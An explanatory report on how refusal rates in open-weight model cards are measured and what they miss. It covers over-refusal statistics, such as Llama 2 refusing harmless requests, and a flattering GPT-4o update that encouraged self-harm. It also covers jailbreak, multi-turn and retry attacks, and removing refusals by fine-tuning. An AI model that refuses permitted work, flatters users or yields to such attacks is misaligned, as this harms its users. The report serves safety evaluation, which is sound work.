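# Refusal Rates in Open-Weight Model Cards and What They Show About Safety

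## Open-weight models, refusal training and model cards

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers who release one nearly always publish a model card with it, a document that describes the model's uses, limits and test results. The safety results often include a refusal rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model declines to answer.

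Suppose a model card reports that a language model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, and someone then downloads the weights onto a rented computer. The developer does not know who this person is, cannot see what they type, and cannot stop them from training the model further on examples of harmful requests with full answers. The reported refusal rate was accurate for the model the developer uploaded. How well it predicts the behavior of the retrained model depends on how the original model came to refuse such requests.

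### Weights and pretraining

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of simple connected units, and predicts what text should come next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the right one and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. What the model learns is stored in the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports about 117 billion parameters for the larger of the two open-weight models the company released that August. They take up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

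Nearly all of the expense goes into the first stage, pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and trains it to predict each next fragment. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook well, a model has to learn some chemistry, and the same is true of programming or French. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The whole training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours.

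Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions in the same style. The pretraining objective rewards predicting text and does not reward refusing dangerous requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusals come from the second stage, post-training. One common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer shows the model requests paired with the answers it should give, such as a recipe for a question about baking or a polite refusal for a question about nerve agents. Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer is scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer who wants the model to refuse harmful requests gives those refusals high scores.

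Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The procedure is the same whatever the examples contain. A clinic can fine-tune a model on medical notes, and a university can fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. A developer can use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse requests, and someone else can use it to remove those refusals. LoRA, a popular version that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on with less than 1% as many parameters.

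The effect of this second stage is clear in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers also released intermediate versions. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of harmful requests and used an automated judge to label the answers. The judge labeled 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% for the finished chat version.

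The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave real help with the request, so a rambling non-answer passed. The base model's starting figure of 39% is therefore not evidence that it was refusing requests. Further training does not necessarily lower the figure. One experimental branch of the same family, which went through reinforcement learning on general tasks, reached 55.7%. The comparison is loose because the branches differ in several respects, but it is consistent with the simple explanation that models refuse when their post-training trains them to.

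That post-training used far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same Olmo model was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens (word fragments) and post-trained on 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to one. Only part of the post-training data concerns safety. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, the supervised stage has 2.1 million examples, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset.

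### What refusal training leaves in place

Even a short period of post-training can do a lot of damage to what a model learned in pretraining. But *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) argues that post-training mostly changes a model's manner. Its "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which style of answer to use with people. If that is right, a modest set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant, and Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 for the purpose. On this view, refusal is one more style of answer.

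In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that models kept improving on reasoning tasks as the number of fine-tuning examples grew, and that post-training could help a model take in new knowledge. One problem in the debate was that words like "knowledge" had no agreed meaning.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how much information it takes to get good performance out of a model. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model's weights. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough. Pretrained models could already reach strong scores, though sometimes only with programs of several gigabytes, and post-training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude. On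 their account, post-training makes an existing ability easy to reach. Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy.

For interpreting a refusal rate, whether post-training removes knowledge matters more than the dispute over whether it can add any. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) examined the internals of models trained on artificial tasks so that they could track each skill. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying skill. It usually added a thin layer on top, which they called a "wrapper", that made the skill look as if it had changed. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the skill back.

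Those settings were controlled and synthetic, far from a commercial chatbot, but studies of larger models point the same way. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes pretrained models as naturally resistant to forgetting, meaning that a skill that seems gone after fine-tuning often returns with the right prompt or a little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, applies the wrapper account to safety training and notes that ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated work can accidentally loosen the wrapper.

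A developer who wants a model to lack dangerous knowledge has a better chance by keeping that knowledge out of the training data. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. Wallace and colleagues, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), add that OpenAI also roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), report that filtering clearly succeeded in some experiments but was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of the filter matter a good deal. A model that declines to explain how to make a toxin gets the same score on a refusal test whether or not it knows how.

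### Served models and downloaded models

Most people use AI through a served model, where the weights stay on the company's computers and users exchange text with the model over the internet. Trained refusals are only one of several layers of protection in this setup. The company can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and require identification before it unlocks sensitive uses. It can also change the model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it had made the model excessively flattering and had led it to encourage self-harm.

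Casper and colleagues compare that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which by their count had over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have rolled that release back. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, and many honest users will welcome it, but the person running the model decides whether to turn it on. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise notes that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs depend on whoever controls the machine, which after a download is the user.

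If a developer finds a fault in an open-weight model and publishes a repaired version, downstream users may not adopt it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider that a real obstacle for casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies people already have. A developer can also gain time by releasing a model in stages. The Chinese company Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then offered it to a wider public through its own service, and only afterwards released the weights, a step it cannot undo.

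*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after a model's release. It adds that most people who download a model could not retrain it and would not try, but a competent team can remove the refusals once and post the altered copy for everyone else. However, it says the largest models need so much computing power that mainly well-resourced groups could seriously misuse them.

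A high refusal rate can also be fragile on a model that a company serves without releasing its weights. Many companies sell fine-tuning for such models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used it to remove safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a company that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the examples a customer submits, cut the customer off, or withdraw the service.

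The same freedoms bring most of the benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine the model directly, hospitals can keep patient records on their own premises, and people whom large companies overlook can adapt a model to their needs. Bengio and colleagues concede that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Developers and regulators therefore need to know how dangerous a given model is, and the model card is the natural place to look.

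### Model cards and their readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), arguing that people choosing a trained model had no standard way to learn where it worked and where it failed. (The paper appeared at a conference in January 2019 and usually carries that date.) They proposed a one- or two-page record of who built the model and when, what it was for, how the developer tested it and on what data, along with ethical considerations and caveats. They especially wanted developers to break results down by group, since a face-recognition system with good average accuracy can still fail badly on darker-skinned women.

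"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two worked examples, a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each of which does one job. It proposes that a card list uses outside the model's scope, an idea taken partly from warning labels on food and toys. Those labels are meant to help buyers who want to use a product properly, not to describe what a hostile buyer could build from its parts.

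The format spread when some of its inventors moved to Hugging Face, which made the card a standard file on each model's page. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the 500 most-downloaded models there in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them, 376 with safety-specific fields. Cards for large language models have also outgrown the two-page limit. The gpt-oss card runs to more than thirty pages, while other developers publish a short card and put the test results in a separate technical report. In this report, "model card" covers both the card and the technical report.

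OpenAI normally calls such a document a "system card". It called the one for gpt-oss a "model card" because, OpenAI explained, other people would build the systems around these models and decide how to keep them safe.

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to be read by engineers comparing models, firms deciding whether to adopt one, software developers designing a product around a model's output, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. For open-weight language models, the list should include safety researchers who want to check the developer's results. These readers need different things from a refusal rate. A firm building a homework helper will probably run the weights as published and wants to know what happens when a pupil types something appalling, so a refusal rate of 99 out of 100 is useful to it. An official worried about biological weapons has to consider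 what the model could do for a stranger who spends a week retraining it on a rented computer.

In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI treated the model's default behavior and the harm its weights could enable as separate matters. It tested the default model, then trained a copy to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested that copy, and did not release it. When a developer publishes only a refusal rate, a firm asking how the released model behaves by default and an official asking what harm the weights could enable both have to work from that one figure.

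## How a refusal rate is calculated

To get a refusal rate, a tester picks a set of harmful requests, settles how to run the model, collects its answers, labels each answer as a refusal or not, and then divides:

refusal rate = answers labeled as refusals ÷ answers judged

If a tester sends N requests and collects k answers to each, the refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by N × k. Two careful testers can get very different rates from the same weights because of differences in what they did before this calculation.

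### Choosing the requests

Testers measure refusals on a sample of harmful requests, usually a published set. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote 510 harmful tasks, 400 of them text-only, on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons. They tried to leave out tasks with an obvious innocent use, such as writing encryption functions, which both security developers and ransomware authors need. They also wanted some tasks that could not be done with a search engine. Using Google, one of them could answer half of 20 requests from AdvBench, an older set, and refusing requests like those prevents little harm. The same person could answer none of 20 HarmBench tasks sampled from a group that comes with background documents.

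Published sets can also weight topics unevenly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests asked for bomb-making instructions. The paper's own set, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories that the big providers all forbid. Each request has a checkable answer that someone with internet access could write within an hour. Both teams were mainly interested in jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals, but testers often send the same requests undisguised.

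Those sets date from early 2024. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to careless financial advice, and has a public practice set of prompts and a hidden set. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* limits the imagined users to people who are "naive or moderately knowledgeable" and have malicious or vulnerable intent, which excludes experts.

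### System prompt and sampling

A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Whoever runs an open-weight model writes its system prompt. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave 200 unsafe requests to a 7-billion-parameter open model from the French company Mistral, first with no system prompt and then with one that stressed safety. The model fully refused 23.5% of the requests without the prompt and 87.5% with it. The weights were the same both times, so a refusal rate published without its system prompt is hard to interpret.

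The tester also has to choose how the software picks words. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request normally gets the same answer. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, so the model may answer a request today that it refused yesterday. Mazeika, Röttger and their colleagues all took the most likely token. This method takes little compute and gives repeatable results, but it shows only one of the many answers that users could get.

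Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of an answer could shift the success rates in earlier jailbreak studies by up to 30%. Those studies searched answers for stock refusal phrases, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens. Earlier papers had used different lengths, and the team concluded that comparing scores across those papers was close to meaningless.

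### Refusals, violations and harmless answers

Model cards use several measures with similar names. A refusal rate is the share of answers in which the model declines. A violation rate is the share of answers that break a written policy, whatever form they take. Latif and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 are violation rates, since their judge checked whether answers gave real help with the harmful request. A harmlessness score is either an average rating or 100% minus the violation rate.

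An answer can be harmless without being a refusal. In one example from Souly and colleagues, a jailbroken model agrees to a harmful request but then only prints the request back in pieces, which is no help to the user. AILuminate's policy on specialized advice counts financial or medical advice as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer, so a model that answers the question and adds a disclaimer has complied with the request without a violation.

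Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 80, steers 12 toward something harmless, and gives real help with 8. Its refusal rate is 80%, its violation rate is 8%, and its harmlessness score is 92%. One model card could report 80% and another 92% for the same answers, and a reader who took both for refusal rates would think the second model was much safer.

The label for those 12 middle cases depends on the scoring rules. Röttger and colleagues count an answer that only suggests alternatives as a full refusal. They also have a category for partial refusals, in which the model both declines and answers. In one example, a model refused to suggest harmful activities and then listed pleasant ways to kill time at an airport. The Mistral model without a system prompt fully refused 23.5% of the unsafe requests and partially refused another 12.5%, so its refusal rate was 36% if partial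 refusals are counted. The compliance rate equals 100% minus the refusal rate only if every answer gets one of two labels.

The over-refusal rate uses the same division, but only on harmless requests. XSTest has 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as "kill a Python process", and 200 unsafe requests that closely resemble the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests, partially refused another 21.6%, and fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe ones. The result for unsafe requests alone would not show that the model also refused harmless questions, including some about video games.

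*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used one language model to write harmful requests and rewrite each into harmless lookalikes. A panel of three other models then voted out any that were still harmful. The benchmark has 80,000 requests judged harmless, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and 600 toxic requests for contrast. Across 32 models, the rankings by refusal of toxic requests and by refusal of harmless ones had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical order. Most models of that time apparently refused more harmful requests by refusing more of everything, although newer versions tended to over-refuse less. Because the panel's votes were imperfect, some of the hard requests are probably harmful, and a model that rightly refuses one is counted as over-refusing.

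### The judge

People are the most reliable at judging whether an answer is a refusal, but they are slow and expensive, so testers use software that looks for phrases like "I cannot", or a judge model that reads the request and the answer and assigns a label. Röttger and colleagues labeled the same answers all three ways. The table gives the share of their 200 unsafe requests that each method counted as refused. It leaves out partial refusals except under phrase matching, which cannot distinguish them from full refusals.

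| Model that answered | People | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 97.5% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 23.5% | 7.5% | 26.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 87.5% | 67% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | 97.5% | 96% | 88% |

Using a different judge on the same answers changed Llama 2's refusal rate by 25 percentage points. The models' ranking changed much less than their refusal rates did. Phrase matching mistook "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster" for a refusal, and GPT-4 declined to label 11 of the Mistral model's worst answers, apparently because of its own safety training.

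Phrase matching works reasonably well when models refuse in stock phrases. On samples of OR-Bench answers, Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's labels by only 2.4% for one model and 1.2% for another. Phrase matching works badly on the strange answers that jailbreaks produce. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers, most of them to jailbreak prompts, on a scale from 0 (no harmful help) to 1. Phrase matching overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, because it counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. The judge model from HarmBench overstated it by 0.013, and their own judge, from StrongREJECT, by 0.012.

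Those two judges agree closely with people on average, but they follow different rules. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to do the task, even if the computer code it wrote does not work. They wanted to measure willingness separately from skill. The StrongREJECT judge measures both at once:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the ratings for how specific and how convincing the answer is run from 1 to 5, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A non-refusing answer rated 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. Any refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that complies but has no useful content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which tell it to "err on the side of giving higher scores" when in doubt.

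A model that complies with harmful requests but answers them poorly therefore looks bad under the HarmBench rule and fairly good under StrongREJECT's. The HarmBench rule is the better guide to whether safety training taught the model to refuse. StrongREJECT's comes closer to measuring what a malicious user would get, but a low score could mean either that the model refused or that it didn't know the answer.

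Judges have improved since 2023, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several and found that the choice of judge can still change a study's conclusion. StrongREJECT's approach, which checks for a refusal before rating the content, did consistently well. All the judges had more trouble with ambiguous answers that were not refusals, and those answers determine whether a model with few outright failures gets 97% or 99%.

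### Sampling error and saturated tests

Adding requests to a test reduces sampling error, which is larger than many readers would guess, but it does not reduce judge error. If a model refuses 99% of requests and the judge mistakes 2% of those refusals for compliance, the measured rate will average about 97% whether the test has a hundred requests or a million.

Take the model from the introduction that refused 99 of 100 requests. The textbook margin of error gives a 95% interval that runs past 100%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula behaves better near the ends of the scale. For an observed share p among n answers, with z = 1.96, the interval is

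[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.99 and n = 100, the interval is about 94.6% to 99.8%. The model's true refusal rate on requests of this kind could plausibly be 95%, which is five times the failure rate the test found. For a model that refused 97 of the 100 requests, the interval is 91.5% to 99.0%. The intervals overlap so much that the test is a poor basis for ranking the two models.

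A perfect score also leaves doubt about a model's true failure rate. If a model complies with a share f of requests, the chance that it refuses 100 in a row is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when f is just under 3%, so a model that refuses all 100 requests could still have a failure rate near 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a good approximation of this upper limit. If a model refused all 313 of StrongREJECT's requests, the limit would be about 1%. AILuminate reserves its top grade, Excellent, for systems with violations in under 0.1% of answers, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 3,000 answers without a violation.

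These calculations treat each request as an independent draw from a larger population, which overstates how much information most benchmarks provide. For example, 24 versions of a question about bombs provide less information than 24 unrelated questions.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when most models score near the top, because it can no longer distinguish between them. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page classes the test as saturated, based on 81 models' answers to its 400 text requests. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* and *SimpleSafetyTests* pages do the same for those two tests, the second of which has 100 blunt questions about severe harms. The answers come from the leaderboard of Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), an effort to standardize safety tests. The original HarmBench test wraps its requests in jailbreaks, but the leaderboard sends them undisguised and uses a different judge.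 The result therefore shows that models now refuse plainly worded harmful requests from 2024, but not that they refuse the disguised versions.

No system on AILuminate's first English list earned Excellent, the top grade, and neither did any in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later version with adversarial prompts. The lower grades are relative to a reference built from the two best-scoring open-weight models with under 15 billion parameters. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. If small open models improve and MLCommons updates the reference, a system could drop a grade without changing.

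### Repeated tries

A refusal rate normally describes a single try, but users can ask again. If a model complies with probability q each time and the tries are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in m tries is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. A model with a 98% refusal rate (q = 2%) would therefore have about a 64% chance of complying at least once in 50 tries.

Real tries are not independent, however, because a model refuses some requests almost every time and answers others almost every time. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each five times on 15 open-weight models. The models complied in about 15% of runs. If the tries were independent, they would have complied at least once with 56% of requests, but the actual figure was 28.8%. Averaging over very different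 models explains part of this gap, but there is also a gap for the most compliant model alone. It complied in 44.2% of runs, which under independence predicts at least one compliant answer for about 95% of requests, but the actual figure was 68.3%.

So the formula gives something near the worst case, but a single-try rate still makes a model look safer than it is when users can retry. Running the model at temperature zero hides the problem, because every try gives the same answer. The security company Gray Swan addresses this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by labeling the scores for chemical and biological safeguards "chance of a break within one attempt".

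### Conversations, languages and tools

Most refusal benchmarks test one message and one answer at a time. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) notes that HarmBench and AILuminate are both single-turn by design and argues that such tests understate the risk from persistent users. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), also from Cisco, tested eight unaltered open-weight models with adversarial prompts and found an average failure rate of 13.11% for single messages and 64.21% for longer conversations. The exact figures deserve some caution because Cisco sells protection against such attacks and a judge model did the labeling. The direction of the result fits broader findings on adversarial prompts. MLCommons tested 39 models under attack, and none did as well as on the ordinary AILuminate test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes good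 AILuminate grades in normal use and lower performance from every model under attack.

The language of the prompts also affects the refusal rate. An earlier paper had claimed that GPT-4 would comply with 43% of harmful requests if the user asked in a little-spoken language. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. The refusal rate fell, but the model also seemed to have lost much of its ability to help, so a violation rate would have risen only a little. It is safest to treat a score as valid only for the language of the test. AILuminate has separate versions in English and French, and MLCommons lists Chinese and Hindi versions as still in development.

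Refusals are also harder to count when models can use tools, because a model can act before it replies. Arena tested models in a sandbox with no internet connection and let them work on each task. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases, the model used a tool before finally refusing. A judge that reads only the final message would record a refusal and miss the tool use.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

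On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm best known for ranking models by ability, published *Toward a safer future*, which introduced a Safety Index covering 56 models. The index is the most prominent current attempt to combine these measures. It includes five tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. Four draw on public evaluations, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

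The first of these comes from a test that fixes several weaknesses of the older sets. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, each with four to seven questions of its own for the judge model, which makes the scoring less open-ended. According to Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart and a panel of judge models scores the responses.

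The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgment such as political bias. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the first. Without the second, a model that refused everything would rank first.

A weighted mean like this can hide large differences between models. If refusals got 70% of the weight, for example, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 56% of harmless ones would score 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 56 = 85.4. A model that refuses 80% and answers 98% would get the same score, 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 98 = 85.4. The first would frustrate its users by refusing 44% of harmless requests, while the second would help with one harmful request in five. Anyone using the index should look at the two rates separately.

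For open-weight models, the firm's most important choice is to run them locally, without any separate safety classifiers. It tests companies' closed models through the companies' own services, where a refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Testing open-weight models without filters is stricter and more realistic, since a person who downloads the weights can leave the filters out.

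Artificial Analysis describes this setup as a simulation of "how a motivated actor could engage with each model". For open-weight models the simulation is incomplete, because a motivated actor can also retrain the model, and Artificial Analysis describes no test that alters the weights. The index also has to cover closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot access, so its tests rely on what the tester sends to the model. Even the adversarial test measures only how well the model resists adversarial input with its published weights.

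### What the number estimates

Write θ for the model's weights, s for the system prompt and sampling settings, D for the distribution of requests that the benchmark represents, and J for the judge. The refusal rate is an estimate of

R(θ, s, D, J) = the probability that J labels the answer a refusal, for a request drawn from D and a model with weights θ running under s

The Wilson interval accounts only for random variation in the sample drawn from D. It does not account for a biased judge, a different system prompt, or users whose requests differ greatly from the benchmark's. Fine-tuning replaces θ with different weights, whose refusal rate the tester has not measured.

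## What developers report about their open-weight models

A reader comparing the safety results in two model cards needs to know which version of each model the developer tested, which prompts it used, and what the results were. It also helps to know whether the developer measured what the model can do when it does not refuse. Developers vary widely in how much of this they publish, and even a long technical report may omit all of it.

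### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 in 2026 as a family of five open-weight models. The model card summarizes their safety results in one paragraph. Google DeepMind writes that the models "produced minimal policy violations" at every size, did better than earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and kept unjustified refusals low. The paragraph gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how often the models violated policy or refused without justification.

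The card lists the content that the policies forbid: sexual content involving children, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It mentions automated and human evaluations but does not name a set of prompts, give the number of requests or describe the judge.

Developers usually put such details in the technical report. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the card's safety claims almost word for word, again without figures. Its twelve tables cover the memory each model needs, scores on mathematics and coding tests to a tenth of a point, and the models' ratings, with margins of error, in a contest where people vote on chatbot answers, but none covers safety. Google DeepMind presumably has the safety figures, since it would probably have had to score both generations to find improvements over Gemma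 3 in every category.

Both documents add that all testing took place "without safety filters". A safety filter is separate from the model, so removing it does not remove the trained refusals, which are in the weights. The technical report describes "train-time mitigations" that bring the models into line with Google's policies, so the tested models had already been through safety training.

Google DeepMind says it left out the filters to measure the model's "inherent capabilities and behaviors". That is a fair way to measure behavior but not dangerous capabilities, because trained refusals can hide them. Neither document reports a result for a version of Gemma 4 with its trained refusals removed.

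Google DeepMind released each model in two variants, one with only pretraining and one with post-training as well. The safety paragraph also appears on the download page of the pretrained 31-billion-parameter model, but the results probably describe only the post-trained variant. The technical report discusses aligning the fine-tuned models with the policies, and a low rate of unjustified refusals would mean little for a model without refusal training. A person who wants a Gemma 4 without refusal training can therefore download one from Google, though it would be a clumsy assistant until someone trained it further. Google DeepMind did filter the pretraining data to reduce unsafe output, but the sentence about minimal violations is a poor guide to what the pretrained model would write.

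Outside testers have supplied some of the missing numbers. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested three generations of Gemma using an automated search that evolves varied attack prompts against each model. The attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time against Gemma 3 and 12.3% of the time against Gemma 4, which supports Google DeepMind's claim of a large improvement. However, Gemma 3 was a weak baseline, with a rate 14.7 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's, possibly because the changes that let it handle images disrupted its safety training.

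Gemma 4's remaining failures varied widely by category of attack. Four categories had success rates at or near zero, while attacks that sought misinformation succeeded 52.8% of the time. The card's list of five kinds of content does not include misinformation. A model could therefore produce misinformation in response to more than half of those attacks and still have "minimal policy violations" as Google DeepMind defines them.

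### gpt-oss

OpenAI's card for its two gpt-oss models is much more specific. OpenAI tested the models in their default state on two sets of prompts. The first is its standard set of requests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice. The second, Production Benchmarks, is newer and harder, with conversations that resemble real use and often have several turns. For each set, a table gives scores by category for both gpt-oss models and two of OpenAI's closed models, o4-mini and GPT-4o.

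On the standard set, both gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini. On the harder set, they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini. The main exception was the smaller model's score for illicit and violent requests, which was lower than o4-mini's but higher than GPT-4o's.

A difference of one or two points can matter a good deal near the top of the scale. If o4-mini scored 99% in a category and gpt-oss scored 97%, gpt-oss would fail three times as often. Both sets of prompts are OpenAI's own, so the scores are not comparable with those of other developers.

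Using o4-mini as the baseline helps a firm decide which model to build on. It is less useful for comparing risks, because o4-mini's weights were never available to download.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI did address the risk from retraining by testing a copy it had trained to be harmful. According to *gpt oss*, the web version of the card, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data with filters it had already used for GPT-4o.

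### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The card on the model's download page, *Kimi K3*, gives scores on more than forty benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision. The card has no safety section and doesn't describe how the model responds to harmful requests. It gives no refusal rate, violation rate or list of forbidden uses, though the page links to a longer report.

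Refusals come up only once, in a footnote about other companies' models. Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark has 80 tasks, some related to cybersecurity, and Moonshot counted how many its competitors' models refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Claude Fable 5 refused 1 and hit a "fallback" on 13 more, which apparently means that another model took over. The footnote gives no such count for Kimi K3.

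Disclosing refusals is fair because they lower a capability score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8 on the benchmark and Kimi K3 scored 72.9. If Sol's ten refusals counted as zeros, its average on the other 70 tasks was about 74. Kimi K3's average on those 70 tasks is unknown, so this does not show that Sol is the better programmer. But the gap between the two scores may be due more to Sol's refusals than to weaker programming skill.

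Information missing from a model's original card can also be missing from later ones. NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 on its site with a card in NVIDIA's own format, which has fields for how the developer collected and labeled test data. NVIDIA filled them in with "Undisclosed".

Refusal figures for Kimi K3 appear in another developer's report, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), which describes a family of open-source models and gives results from 88 chat-safety tasks. Its developers ran their largest model, with 375 billion parameters, alongside Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used the same software and judge for all three, which removes two of the biggest obstacles to comparing refusal rates.

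K2-Horizon's best results were on direct requests for harm, where it averaged 0.976 over 23 tasks, the highest of the three models. That average could come from 23 scores of about 98%, or from 22 perfect scores and one of about 45%, so it can hide a bad failure on a single task. On conversations with several turns, K2-Horizon scored 0.970 and Kimi K3 scored 0.975. If each conversation is scored as a pass or a fail, distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take roughly 8,000 independent conversations per model.

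The developers chose the tasks and the judge, which is a reason for some caution about their model's first place. They do report that it did worse than Kimi K3 on over-refusal, bias, and cybersecurity and privacy. The model refused requests for direct harm most often but had a weaker result on over-refusal, which also fits the pattern that Cui and colleagues found in older models.

One of the tests uses requests that are harmful in the context of the United Arab Emirates. K2-Horizon refused 99.5% of them, its predecessor K2-V2 refused all of them, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96.0%. The developers suggest that the last two did not recognize some of the prompts as harmful without the regional context. If so, the test partly measures whether a model applies the benchmark's standard of harm for one country, and the lower refusal rates might not matter to readers elsewhere.

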